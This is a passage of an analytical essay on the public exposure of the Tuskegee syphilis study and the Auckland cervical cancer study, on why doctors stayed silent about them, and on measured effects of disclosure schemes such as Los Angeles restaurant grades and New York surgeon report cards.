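These cases are a minimum, because an objection is in the archive only if someone wrote it down, someone else kept it, and the CDC later produced it. People who complained over lunch or after a lecture may not appear in it.

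Some officials may have disapproved of the study without leaving a record of it. Don Prince, an official in the CDC's venereal disease branch, told a reporter in 1972 that he had been "unpleasantly surprised" to learn of the study when he arrived, and that he thought the PHS should have ended it and given the men penicillin after the Second World War. Historians might never have known his view if the reporter hadn't asked. It isn't clear from his remark whether he had said anything to his superiors.

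The men also objected to the parts of the study they could see. Austin Deibert reported in 1939 that they hated the spinal taps and warned that the PHS might have to abandon the test to keep the study going. Some refused examinations because they did not feel sick and saw no benefit. The PHS took these complaints seriously because it needed the men's cooperation, whereas it needed nothing from Schatz. But the men could not object to being left untreated, because they believed they were getting treatment.

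For these reasons, no one can tell from the archive what fraction of readers disapproved. The surviving letters are consistent with Gibson and Schatz having been almost alone, but also with dozens of doctors having protested privately. If dozens did protest, that would reflect better on the medical profession and worse on the officials who ignored them.

### From the leak to the law

After he left the PHS, Buxtun tried to interest journalists he knew in San Francisco. One told him over pizza to give them a break. Eventually Edith Lederer, a young reporter at the Associated Press (AP), borrowed his documents. In July 1972 she handed them to Jean Heller, an AP investigative reporter who was covering the Democratic convention in Miami Beach. (J. R. Heller, the PHS doctor who co-wrote the 1946 paper on deaths, is a different person.)

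*Tuskegee syphilis exposé at 50* (Breed, 2022) describes how Heller confirmed the story. The PHS at first refused to discuss the study. Heller asked around at medical schools and even asked her mother's gynecologist, who did not believe it was happening. One of her sources remembered reading about it in a small medical publication. At the public library in Washington, she found a journal that had been printing the study's results every couple of years. She took it to the PHS, and officials agreed to talk.

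This is the best evidence that the papers helped to end the study. Over thirty-six years they had led very few readers to protest, but they made it pointless for the PHS to stonewall a reporter. They probably saved Heller some time, though she might have managed without them, since she had the leaked documents and the agency was not denying that the study existed.

Events then moved quickly.

| Date | Event | Time since the story |
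|---|---|---|
| 25 July 1972 | The Washington Star runs the AP story on its front page | 0 days |
| 27 July 1972 | The CDC's venereal disease branch completes a background paper on the study | 2 days |
| 24 August 1972 | Merlin DuVal, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the PHS's parent department, announces an advisory panel | 30 days |
| 28 August 1972 | HEW formally appoints the panel | 34 days |
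| October 1972 | The panel advises HEW to stop the study | About 3 months |
| 28 October 1972 | The Washington Post reports that HEW will end the study | 95 days |
| November 1972 | HEW officially ends the study | Nearly 4 months |
| 28 April 1973 | The panel delivers its final report | 277 days |
| 1973 | A Senate subcommittee holds hearings on human experimentation | Within a year |
| July 1974 | The National Research Act becomes law | Just under 2 years |

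For comparison, 2,601 days passed between Schatz's letter and the story. Gibson's letter was about seventeen years old by then.

The panel had nine members, five of them Black. It seems to have advised stopping the study before it saw the evidence that officials had ignored earlier warnings. The Wall Street Journal quoted Schatz's letter and the Lucas memo, and Katz, a panel member, wrote about the article on 27 November. The order of the library's catalogue suggests that the CDC supplied the two documents only after that. So what the PHS openly acknowledged about the study was enough for the panel to advise stopping it, without proof of a cover-up.

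In its final report, the panel judged that the study had been "ethically unjustified" in 1932, though it acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight and that social standards had changed. It also found that the PHS should have made penicillin available to the men by 1953. Katz thought these findings too mild and wrote in a separate statement that the researchers had "exploited, manipulated, and deceived" the men.

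The National Research Act set up a commission to write rules for research on people. Researchers with federal funding now had to obtain consent and submit their plans to a review board. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* says the hearings that followed the Tuskegee story helped lead to the law. But pressure for reform had begun before the story. Henry Beecher, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital, had reviewed 100 consecutive articles from one leading journal and found 12 with serious ethical problems. His 1966 article about them also pushed Congress towards legislation, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. Heller's story, which was the main reason the Tuskegee study ended, was therefore only part of the reason for the law.

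### What the newspaper story changed

Most of the facts in the story were old, and some were wrong in ways that made the PHS look better. The text, which the AP reprinted as *50th anniversary* (Heller, 2022), reported that about 200 men went untreated and that the other half of the syphilitic group received the best treatment then known. The journals had reported 399 men with syphilis, all of them supposedly untreated. The story gave the same seven deaths from syphilis as the 1969 committee. It cited "an American Medical Association study" for a 17 percent loss of life expectancy, although this figure matches the PHS's own 1954 paper. It did not mention that doctors had told the men they were being treated for bad blood. Someone who had followed the journals closely would have had a more accurate idea of how much harm the study had done than a reader of the Washington Star.

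The story added an admission by J. D. Millar, then head of the CDC's venereal disease branch, that the men had not been given penicillin when it became available and that he could see no reason why they could not have been treated. He also said that the PHS had dropped some men from the study after they got penicillin for other illnesses. His account made it much harder to blame the lack of treatment on poverty or the men's stoicism.

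Heller's story also framed the study in a new way. Its first sentence described "human guinea pigs, denied proper medical treatment", who had died of syphilis. Schuman and his colleagues had reported the same shortage of treatment as good news for the research. Her story clearly questioned the morality of the study, which she remembered the journal articles never doing.

Perhaps the most important change was who had to respond. Schatz sent his complaint about a paper to the people who wrote it, and Buxtun sent his to the man running the study. They could ignore the complaints without consequences, and conceding anything would have meant admitting a problem with their own work. After 25 July, the person who had to respond was DuVal, who ranked above the PHS and had no papers to defend. Even Millar was in an easier position than Brown had been, because he took over the branch after the decisions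 of 1969 and 1970. He told Heller that he had "serious doubts" about the study. But he was still running it, and PHS doctors were still collecting data and performing autopsies, so his private doubts had not been enough to stop it.

The audience now included voters, members of Congress and the men themselves, and they were reading in 1972, after the civil rights movement and the assassination of Martin Luther King. Buxtun had predicted that the men's race would make the study explosive, and he recalled that Lederer's first question was whether all of them were Black. The same article might have achieved much less in 1955, when Gibson wrote his letter. With only one case, it is impossible to separate the effect of the newspaper from the effect of the date.

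Doctors' reactions changed far less than the public's. In 1973 Katz observed that the medical profession's national association, societies and journals had mostly ignored the exposure. The one lengthy editorial he knew of, in the Southern Medical Journal of October 1972, defended the study and blamed an "irresponsible press" for publicizing it.

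## Why medical readers stayed silent

A doctor who read about the Tuskegee men and wrote no letter may have noticed nothing wrong, seen the harm but thought the research was worth it, or been appalled and kept quiet. Historians cannot tell from the archives which was true, because in each case there is no letter to find. Scholars have offered several explanations for the silence, and most fit one of these possibilities better than the others.

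### The language of the papers

Martha Solomon, a scholar of rhetoric, argued in 1985 that the papers' style hid the moral question from readers. She analysed them using the literary theorist Kenneth Burke's questions about any account of an action: what happened, who did it, where, by what means and for what purpose. She found two overlapping stories. In one, syphilis is the actor and the men are the place where it acts. In the other, doctors pursue knowledge and the men are their instruments. Neither story includes a doctor who decides not to treat a patient.

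Her method is easiest to see in single phrases. Heller and Bruyere wrote in 1946 about "the effect of the disease on the life span of the human host". In this phrase the disease acts, the man only houses it, and no doctor appears. They could have given the same information by writing that the men were dying early and that the PHS had not treated them. In 1936 Vonderlehr and his co-authors introduced their 399 untreated patients as "The material included in this study", a phrase that could equally describe tissue samples. The 1955 autopsy paper included a tribute to selfless staff and their "search for knowledge for the sake of knowledge".

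The doctors describe their own actions with the mild verbs "observe", "follow" and "survey". Nine of the thirteen titles contain the words "Male Negro", which Solomon thinks made it harder for an almost entirely white readership to identify with the men. She found no evidence that the authors used this style to conceal anything. She thinks they wrote as scientists normally do, and that the habit of detachment blinded them as well as their readers.

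Solomon shows convincingly what the wording left out, but her case that it affected readers is much weaker, because she had no group of readers who saw the same facts in other words. "Host" is standard vocabulary for infectious disease, and she acknowledges that papers on this type of research usually cast patients in these roles. Schatz read the same kind of prose in 1964 and was astounded. Solomon also thought that only one doctor had objected before Buxtun, but Gibson had protested too, so there is slightly less silence to explain.

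Researchers could have tested her theory by showing some doctors the autopsy results as printed and others a version that stated plainly who was withholding treatment, then asking both groups whether the study should continue. Nobody seems to have tried this while the study was running, and it would be harder now because so many doctors would recognise the case.

### Race and the idea of a natural experiment

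Brandt looks for the cause of the silence in what American doctors already believed about Black patients. He quotes early twentieth-century physicians who wrote that syphilis was overwhelming the Black population and that treatment was hopeless because patients would not believe they were ill once they felt well. One doctor estimated that more than half of Black people over 25 had the disease. When the PHS tested people in Macon County for the study, it expected 35 percent to have syphilis and found that 20 percent did.

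A reader who held these beliefs would have seen little to object to, because watching men whom nobody was ever going to treat would have seemed to do no extra harm. Taliaferro Clark, who planned the study, called Macon County a "ready-made situation", and the PHS regarded its work as a "study in nature" rather than an experiment. Brandt answers with a distinction that the French physiologist Claude Bernard drew in 1865. Bernard's definition of a study in nature requires observation without intervention, but the PHS had intervened as soon as it diagnosed the men.

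The best evidence for Brandt's view is the inconsistency of J. E. Moore, whose textbook urged doctors to treat latent syphilis. Moore called an earlier study of untreated patients in Oslo "a never-to-be-repeated human experiment". Yet he advised the PHS on Tuskegee and told Clark that the study would be of "immense value", adding that syphilis in Black patients was "almost a different disease". Moore knew the medical facts as well as anyone, but race seems to have changed the conclusions he drew from them.

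In the Oslo study, C. Boeck, who ran the city's venereal clinic, withheld treatment from almost 2,000 patients between 1890 and 1910. These patients were white, so doctors did not do this kind of research only on Black people. But Boeck believed that the mercury ointments of the time were worthless, and the study ended when an effective arsenic drug became available. The PHS began its own study about two decades after that drug appeared.

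But Brandt's evidence comes mostly from people who planned or ran the study, and the medical articles he quotes on race are decades older than most of the Tuskegee papers. Neither source shows what a subscriber to the Journal of Chronic Diseases believed in 1955. Charles Barnett, a Stanford doctor who wrote none of the papers, may be closer to an ordinary reader. He wrote in 1974 that the PHS had not contrived the lack of treatment, which was "an established fact of which they proposed to take advantage". So at least one doctor still thought of the non-treatment as natural two years after the scandal, although his remark does not mention race.

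Another complication is that Black professionals helped with the study. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, points out that three Black-run institutions coordinated it locally: Tuskegee Institute, the John A. Andrew Memorial Hospital and the Tuskegee Veterans Hospital. Brandt replies that this involvement shows how powerful the racial assumptions were. That may be true, but a refusal by Black doctors would hardly have counted against his theory, so their cooperation is not strong evidence for it. Deception is enough to explain some of the cooperation. Joshua Williams, an intern who helped take the men's blood in 1932, told the government panel that he had thought the visitors were a service group helping local people.

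Brandt also blames the lack of regular review, but the CDC's discussions in 1965 and 1969 did not stop the study. Regular reviews by the same sort of people might also have let it continue.

### The argument that treatment would not have helped

Some readers may have understood the papers and agreed with the researchers. R. H. Kampmeier wrote the defence of the study that Katz complained about, published in the Southern Medical Journal in October 1972. In Brandt's summary, Kampmeier stressed how little doctors knew in 1932 about effective treatment for latent syphilis, and argued that by 1950 penicillin would have been of no value to these men. Solomon reports that defenders also said the drug might have harmed the men, and that Tuskegee was a "study project" rather than a "treatment clinic".

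There was some reason to doubt that treatment would have helped the men much. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* describes the treatment available in 1932 as at least 30 months of toxic heavy metals with a cure rate of 30 percent, and many poor farmers would have struggled to finish it. E. Bruusgaard, who followed up 473 of Boeck's patients in the 1920s, estimated that as many as 70 percent of people with syphilis went through life without inconvenience from it. Penicillin kills the bacteria but cannot repair a badly damaged aorta.

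But a treatment can do a lot of good without curing most people. If Moore's estimates of the risk were right, full treatment in the early 1930s would have spared roughly 80 to 100 of the 399 men from progression, relapse or death. In 1932, the year the study began, the PHS itself sponsored and published a paper in which Moore and six other specialists argued strongly for treating latent syphilis.

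Surgeon General Hugh Cumming wrote that the study might show treatment of latent syphilis to be unnecessary, so some officials may have considered the question open. It should not have stayed open after 1936, when the first Tuskegee paper compared the men in the study with treated patients.

The claim that penicillin would have been useless is strongest for older men with advanced damage. It does not cover the controls who caught syphilis during the study, and Brandt points out that leaving an infectious disease untreated endangered the whole community. The researchers also feared that penicillin had "defeated" their study, which they would have had less reason to fear if treatment had been useless.

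A more recent defence, Spiked's *Tuskegee re-examined*, repeats a friend's guess that a review board applying the norms of 1932 might have approved the project. The board might well have done so, since the 1969 committee let the study continue when it had much less excuse. This would help explain why doctors of the time kept quiet, but it does not show that the men lost nothing.

Kampmeier's article also counts against Solomon's explanation. Kampmeier wrote it after Heller's story had called the men human guinea pigs, so the detached prose of the journals cannot account for his opinion. He was only one specialist, and he was defending his profession during a scandal, but his article makes it more plausible that some earlier readers stayed silent because they agreed with the study.

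### Deference and the cost of speaking up

Solomon also describes the medical journals as a closed network in which doctors wrote for other doctors with the same training and respect for research. Each paper listed its authors' titles and PHS affiliations. Later papers cited earlier ones, and in 1953 Rivers and her co-authors presented the study's length as a distinction, calling it "one of the longest continued medical surveys ever conducted". By then, a reader might reasonably have assumed that several editors and hundreds of specialists had already considered whether the study was acceptable.

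There is no direct evidence that readers thought this way, but Schatz's rereading of the 1964 article hints that he found it hard to believe a respected journal would print such a thing. The assumption would have been a mistake, because all the other readers could have been making it too, and the PHS itself had published almost half of the papers.

Repeated publication can explain only why later readers stayed silent. The 1936 paper was the study's first, so no earlier papers could have made the study look accepted, and historians know of no protest against that paper either.

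Fear for one's career is better documented, because it was apparently one reason Gibson dropped the matter. PHS doctors, by contrast, stood to gain from the study. Solomon quotes Jones's observation that it gave ambitious physicians a chance "to publish and advance their careers".

### What Henry Beecher found in the journals

Beecher's 1966 article, *Ethics and Clinical Research*, is a good test of these explanations because he drew on studies that any subscriber could have read. In one of his examples, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections to study other ways of preventing complications. The historian David Rothman notes in *Strangers at the Bedside* that the men did not know they were in an experiment or that they risked rheumatic fever.

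In another example, even closer to Tuskegee, researchers treating charity patients for typhoid withheld chloramphenicol, an effective drug, from 157 of them, and 36 of those died (23 percent). Of the 251 patients who received the drug, 20 died (8 percent). At the lower rate, 12 or 13 of the 157 would have died, so withholding the drug caused about 23 deaths.

Beecher recognised all of this despite the scientific prose. But he was searching for unethical research, and he may have had a personal reason to be alert to it, having admitted in a 1965 lecture that earlier work in his own laboratory was open to criticism. A doctor reading the same papers for news about typhoid might have missed the ethical problem, as Solomon's theory roughly predicts.

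His survey also suggests that the silence about Tuskegee was fairly normal. Serious problems were common in the journal he sampled, and his examples came from leading medical schools, military hospitals and industry. Features peculiar to Tuskegee, such as its great length or the authority of the PHS, therefore cannot explain most of the cases in which readers let such research pass.

The reaction to Beecher is evidence that many doctors preferred to keep such matters within the profession. According to Harkness, Lederer and Wikler in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, his long 1959 article on research ethics in the Journal of the American Medical Association drew little attention. In 1965 he presented 18 examples to journalists in Michigan, and the Boston Globe ran the story on its front page. Some colleagues accused him of exaggerating and of breaching professional etiquette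 by speaking in public. The American Medical Association's journal rejected a longer version with 50 examples, and the New England Journal of Medicine eventually printed 22. Beecher had held an endowed chair at Harvard since 1941, so he could survive the criticism more easily than a young cardiologist like Schatz.

Harkness and colleagues credit Beecher's article with a significant role in the later federal rules on human research. Beecher was not entirely pleased with this influence, because he doubted that fully informed consent was possible and trusted conscientious researchers more than review committees.

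The dates make his influence hard to measure. *Trends in the Use of Common Words and Patient-Centric Language* calls the new regulations a direct result of the article, but traces them to February 1966, when the Surgeon General asked hospitals and universities to set up review boards. The article did not appear until June, so it cannot have contributed to that request, though his talk to the journalists may have. Congress passed its major reform only after the Tuskegee scandal.

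Beecher's article did even less to stop particular studies. He left out the researchers' names and the references to their papers because a colleague at Harvard Law School had warned him that anyone he named could be sued or prosecuted. A reader outraged by the typhoid study could not easily find out who had run it. Tuskegee was not among the 22 examples, although its thirty-year report had appeared eighteen months earlier, and the study continued for another six years. The Surgeon General who wanted review boards in universities also headed the PHS, which was running the Tuskegee study.

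Maurice Pappworth, an English physician, named researchers and their institutions in his 1967 book *Human Guinea Pigs*. Harkness and colleagues judge that Beecher's less aggressive approach had more immediate influence, partly because other doctors saw him as a member of the elite. But Ingelfinger, in *The Unethical in Medical Ethics*, considered people like Pappworth essential for changing the moral climate.

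### The Auckland cervical cancer study

Doctors at National Women's Hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, carried out a study that is often compared to Tuskegee, but they selected patients by diagnosis, not race. The women had carcinoma in situ, a patch of abnormal cells on the surface of the cervix that can develop into invasive cancer. The University of Otago says that by the mid-1960s almost all specialists worldwide agreed that doctors should remove it completely. Herbert Green, an associate professor at the hospital, disagreed. From 1966 he observed women with the condition without treating them definitively or asking for their consent.

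Green told other doctors what he was doing. In a 1969 paper quoted by NZ Skeptics, he wrote that the only way to settle the question was to follow "adequately diagnosed but untreated lesions indefinitely", and reported that he was doing this with 27 women. But his results were misleading because, according to the Cartwright Inquiry website, which supports the official inquiry's findings, he removed women from his series when they developed invasive cancer. Readers of his papers therefore had less evidence of harm than readers of the Tuskegee papers did.

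Some of his colleagues knew he was wrong. William McIndoe took his concerns to the hospital authorities in the mid-1970s without success, the NZ Herald reports. When he began presenting results at conferences, Professor Bonham, who led the hospital's university department, warned him that any publication had to be acceptable to the staff before he submitted it. McIndoe went ahead, and in 1984 he and three co-authors published a paper in Obstetrics and Gynecology comparing women whose lesions doctors had eliminated with women who still had signs of disease. He and one co-author, Malcolm McLean, had hoped the paper would be incontrovertible evidence of the danger, according to NZHistory's *Cartwright Report condemns treatment of cervical cancer patients*.

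The clearest figures come from *Natural history of cervical neoplasia and risk of invasive cancer in women* (McCredie, Paul and colleagues, 2008), a later review of the hospital's records. The review covers women diagnosed between 1955 and 1976, a wider group than Green's own patients.

| Care the women received | Women | Invasive cancer within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Small biopsies only | 143 | 31.3% |
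| Small biopsies only, with disease persisting within 24 months | 92 | 50.3% |
| Adequate or probably adequate first treatment, and conventional treatment of any recurrence | 593 | 0.7% |

At these rates, about 45 of the 143 women would develop invasive cancer within 30 years, compared with one if they had all had adequate treatment. These figures probably overstate the difference somewhat, because McCredie and colleagues judged whether treatment was adequate partly from the women's later smear tests, which would tend to put women who did well in the adequately treated group. In a 2010 paper, several of the same researchers compared women by what their doctors had first intended, and the risk was still ten times higher for those who had only had biopsies.

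No official inquiry followed the 1984 paper for nearly three years. Two writers, Phillida Bunkle and Sandra Coney, noticed it and published an 18-page article in the magazine *Metro* in June 1987. The government set up a judicial inquiry within ten days, according to the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Inquiry*. The judge, Silvia Cartwright, reported on 5 August 1988 that the article's allegations were largely correct. The Cartwright Inquiry's *Timeline of the Enquiry* quotes her finding that three patients had invasive cancer by the end of 1969, when Green should have seen that his work was unsafe.

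The delay after 1984 mattered because some women were still at risk. Cartwright recommended that independent doctors recall them, but the hospital resisted. The recall found one more death and one more case of invasive cancer, and a quarter of the affected women needed further follow-up.

The two publications come close to the comparison that Solomon lacked. McIndoe and his colleagues were doctors who wanted to expose the harm, but even they gave their paper a title about what the disease does, *The invasive potential of carcinoma in situ of the cervix*. Bunkle and Coney centred their article on Clare Matheson, a patient they called Ruth, who had developed invasive cancer after her doctors at first did only diagnostic biopsies. Their article was easier to understand as an accusation, but it also reached the general public, so the case cannot show whether the wording or the audience made the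 difference.

Doctors at the hospital had other reasons to stay silent. Ron Jones, another of the paper's authors, says in *Revisiting the Unfortunate Experiment in New Zealand* that when he joined the staff he was its youngest member, wanted a permanent contract, and for some years knew little about the experiment. He also says that colleagues treated him with derision and contempt after the paper came out, so they had evidently understood that it was a criticism.

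Unlike the PHS in 1932, the hospital had a committee that reviewed and approved Green's study in advance. According to *Cancer trial approval decried*, a newspaper report from September 1987, a Dr Jordan told the inquiry he assumed that the committee's members knew less about world opinion than Green did, and that Green's "strength of character" had probably influenced them. This weakens the idea that the Tuskegee study survived mainly because it had no review body, since a committee is of little use if its members defer to the person they are reviewing.

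Historians and doctors still argue about Auckland. Linda Bryder, a historian, denied in a 2009 book that there was an experiment or that the women came to any harm. *The 1960s cervical screening incident at National Women's Hospital, Auckland, New Zealand* (Raffle and Gray, 2020) offers a more moderate defence. It describes a "special series" of 33 women, whom Green followed carefully because he was worried that doctors were overtreating harmless lesions. He may well have been sincere, and his worry about overtreatment was reasonable. But a cancer risk of 31 percent is very hard to reconcile with the claim that the women came to no harm.

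The Auckland study and Beecher's examples make it unlikely that race alone explains the silence about Tuskegee. In each case doctors published research that was harming patients, and few of their colleagues protested, even when the researchers had not chosen the patients by race. Race is still the best explanation of why the PHS chose the Tuskegee men and why Moore set aside his own medical advice. It probably also made it easier for white readers to think of the men as research material. But Cartwright criticised the Auckland doctors for treating patients as objects, so doctors could evidently learn to see patients this way without racism.

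## Measured effects of disclosure in restaurants, hospitals and factories

The histories of Tuskegee and Auckland cannot show what the doctors would have done if nobody had published anything. The effects of disclosure laws are easier to measure, because the laws often start on a known date in some places and not in others. If restaurants get cleaner in a county that introduces public grades but not in neighbouring counties, the grades are a plausible cause. This assumes that the counties would otherwise have changed in the same way, and that assumption seems to have been false in the best-known study of this type.

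### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for public hygiene grades, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but now they also issued a card with a letter grade for the restaurant's window. Restaurants had to display the card if their city had adopted the rule, and most cities did so within a year.

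Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5 percent, and that a restaurant with an A took in about 5 percent more revenue than it would have with a B. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had not affected its revenue.

Higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. An A required 90 points, and after the cards were introduced, a large number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors were ignoring a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A.

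They therefore turned to hospital admissions, which inspectors could not adjust. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and digestive illnesses that usually come from food with those that do not. In 1998 food-related admissions fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of the state, while other digestive admissions in Los Angeles rose by 2.9 percent. Using their full statistical model, they estimated that compulsory grades reduced food-related admissions by about 20 percent. But Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 food-related admissions a year, so the fall in 1998 amounted to about 50 people.

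Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader report that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates they identified. Ho and colleagues had relied on the finding when they designed a randomized trial of grades for Seattle and the surrounding county. They began to doubt it when they saw how erratically food-related hospital admissions rise and fall.

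They collected 26 years of hospital records, compared with Jin and Leslie's five, and added laboratory-confirmed cases of illness. The longer series revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It came mainly from contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch, and it hit Southern California but not the north. As the outbreak faded, illness would have fallen faster in Los Angeles than in the rest of the state regardless of what restaurants did.

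Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak and no restaurant grades.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in Orange County. Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's model on the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades that year. They found an "effect" about as large as in Los Angeles, although none of these counties had changed its grading policy.

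The original model also had a technical flaw. It let food-related and other digestive admissions follow separate trends in Los Angeles, but only a single shared trend in the comparison area. The flaw is clearest when the comparison area is the rest of Southern California. Food-related admissions fell by about 17 percent both there and in Los Angeles, and other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 percent in both, so the grades apparently made no difference. But the model combines the two trends in the rest of Southern California into one fall of about 5 percent. This makes Los Angeles appear to have done much better than its neighbours on food-related illness and much worse on other digestive illness, and the two errors together produce an apparent reduction of about a quarter due to grades.

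This flaw explains only part of the original result, and the outbreak is the more serious problem. When Ho and colleagues corrected the flaw but kept the original years, illnesses and comparison with the rest of California, the estimated effect of compulsory grades shrank from about 27 percent to about 18 percent.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They found that the decline in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and Northern California. They agree that it is not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the grades may have had spillover effects on neighbouring counties. Some spillover is possible, but it would have to be very strong for Orange County to improve twice as fast as Los Angeles in the first year. Salmonella there had also fallen by 18 percent in 1996, before anyone had proposed the cards.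 Ho and colleagues tested for regional spillovers and found no significant evidence of them, so the outbreak is a much better explanation.

The corrected estimate for compulsory grades is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out a 15 percent reduction in illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the cards still stands.

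Evidence from other cities also suggests that people respond to grades and that the grades can be unreliable. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure laws, summarises his main findings as grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a project in which researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post hygiene scores online. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one, though this could mean cleaner kitchens or, as in Los Angeles, more lenient inspectors.

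### Surgeons' report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon figures in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not automatically look worse.

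Several early studies of New York found dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had the operation. A surgeon can lower the death rate among those patients by operating better or by turning away the riskiest ones. Risk adjustment cannot fully correct for this. For example, the records may list two patients as diabetic when the surgeon can see that one is far more ill.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, solved this problem by following elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but they have almost no influence over who has a heart attack. The study used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in all other states. It measured how ill patients already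 were mainly by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

| Average hospital costs in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

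Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but surgeons in the two states with report cards operated on healthier people. After adjusting for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that bypass patients were about 4 to 5 percent less ill by this measure because of the report cards. In a survey the paper cites, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

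Sicker patients did worse under New York's report cards. For those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, the chance of returning with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4 percent, and the chance of another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5 percent. The effect on their death rate was unclear, since it was significant under only one of two assumptions about when the report cards took effect. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained only slightly from them.

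Deaths within a year among patients who had surgery fell by about one percentage point, while a group of very ill people became worse off. Anyone who judged the scheme by the published statistic would have thought it was saving lives.

Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the report cards left patients worse off and raised costs. The cards did some good, since sicker heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them.

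Only two states had report cards, so some other change in those states could account for part of the result. When Dranove and colleagues compared them only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, the rise in costs was no longer statistically significant, but the shift to healthier patients and the harm to sicker ones remained. The study covers at most the first four years of the scheme. Bad surgeons might retire or improve in the longer run, so the study cannot show that report cards do permanent harm.

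### How a published fact changes a decision

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) draw on eighteen disclosure policies to explain in general why some schemes work. They describe a cycle in which an organisation publishes information, users change their choices because of it, and the organisation notices and changes its own conduct. A policy can have effects without achieving its aim. For example, a sugar label might lead shoppers to switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which wouldn't protect their hearts.

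Users are most likely to act on information that is easy to understand, helps with a choice they already make, and reaches them when they are making it. Those choices must then affect something the organisation cares about, such as sales or reputation, and the organisation must be able to respond. Fung and colleagues call information "embedded" when it becomes part of someone's normal decision-making, and they argue that highly effective schemes embed it for both users and organisations.

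The Los Angeles restaurant grades have been treated as a model of good disclosure design. Ho and colleagues point out that this view of restaurant grading relied entirely on evidence from Los Angeles, so it helps to check each step separately.

| Step | What should happen in Los Angeles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The information arrives in time | A diner sees a familiar letter grade at the door | The cards were in restaurant windows, compulsory in most places by the end of 1998 |
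| Users act on it | The diner prefers an A to a B | An A brought in about 5 percent more revenue |
| The restaurant feels the choice | A poor grade costs the owner money | The same revenue figures |
| The restaurant responds | The owner cleans the kitchen | Scores rose by about 5 percent, but some of this was probably leniency |
| The harm falls | Fewer people get food poisoning | No clear effect after allowing for the salmonella outbreak |

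The account works well for the first three steps, which get people to pay attention and make the organisation care, but it is much less useful for the last two. A restaurant owner who wants an A grade can clean the kitchen or hope for a generous inspector, and the incentive from customers is the same either way.

The surgery report cards are harder for the theory to explain. Surgeons reacted strongly to them, although Fung and colleagues rate them low for use by patients because the figures were technical and took effort to find. Part of the explanation, as Fung and colleagues acknowledge, is that organisations often act on what they expect users to do. Dranove and colleagues add that a few unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of the rankings and ruin his or her reputation. So publication can have a large effect on conduct even with few readers, if the people it exposes fear it.

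Other schemes failed because readers had no useful choice to make. Since 1983 American employers have had to give workers information about hazardous chemicals. One study found that workers could understand only about 60 percent of the information in the data sheets. Even a worker who understood all of it might have no other job to go to. The colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government introduced in 2002 were easy to read but gave people little idea what to do.

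The Tuskegee papers had the same weakness, because doctors' ordinary work did not include deciding whether the PHS should continue the study. The theory would therefore predict that the papers alone would change very little.

### Factories and toxic releases

A 1986 federal law created the Toxics Release Inventory, which made American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. The scheme seemed likely to do badly. Fung and colleagues rate it low for use by the public, because few people looking for a home see the figures, and it is hard for them to work out what a given number of pounds of a chemical means for their health.

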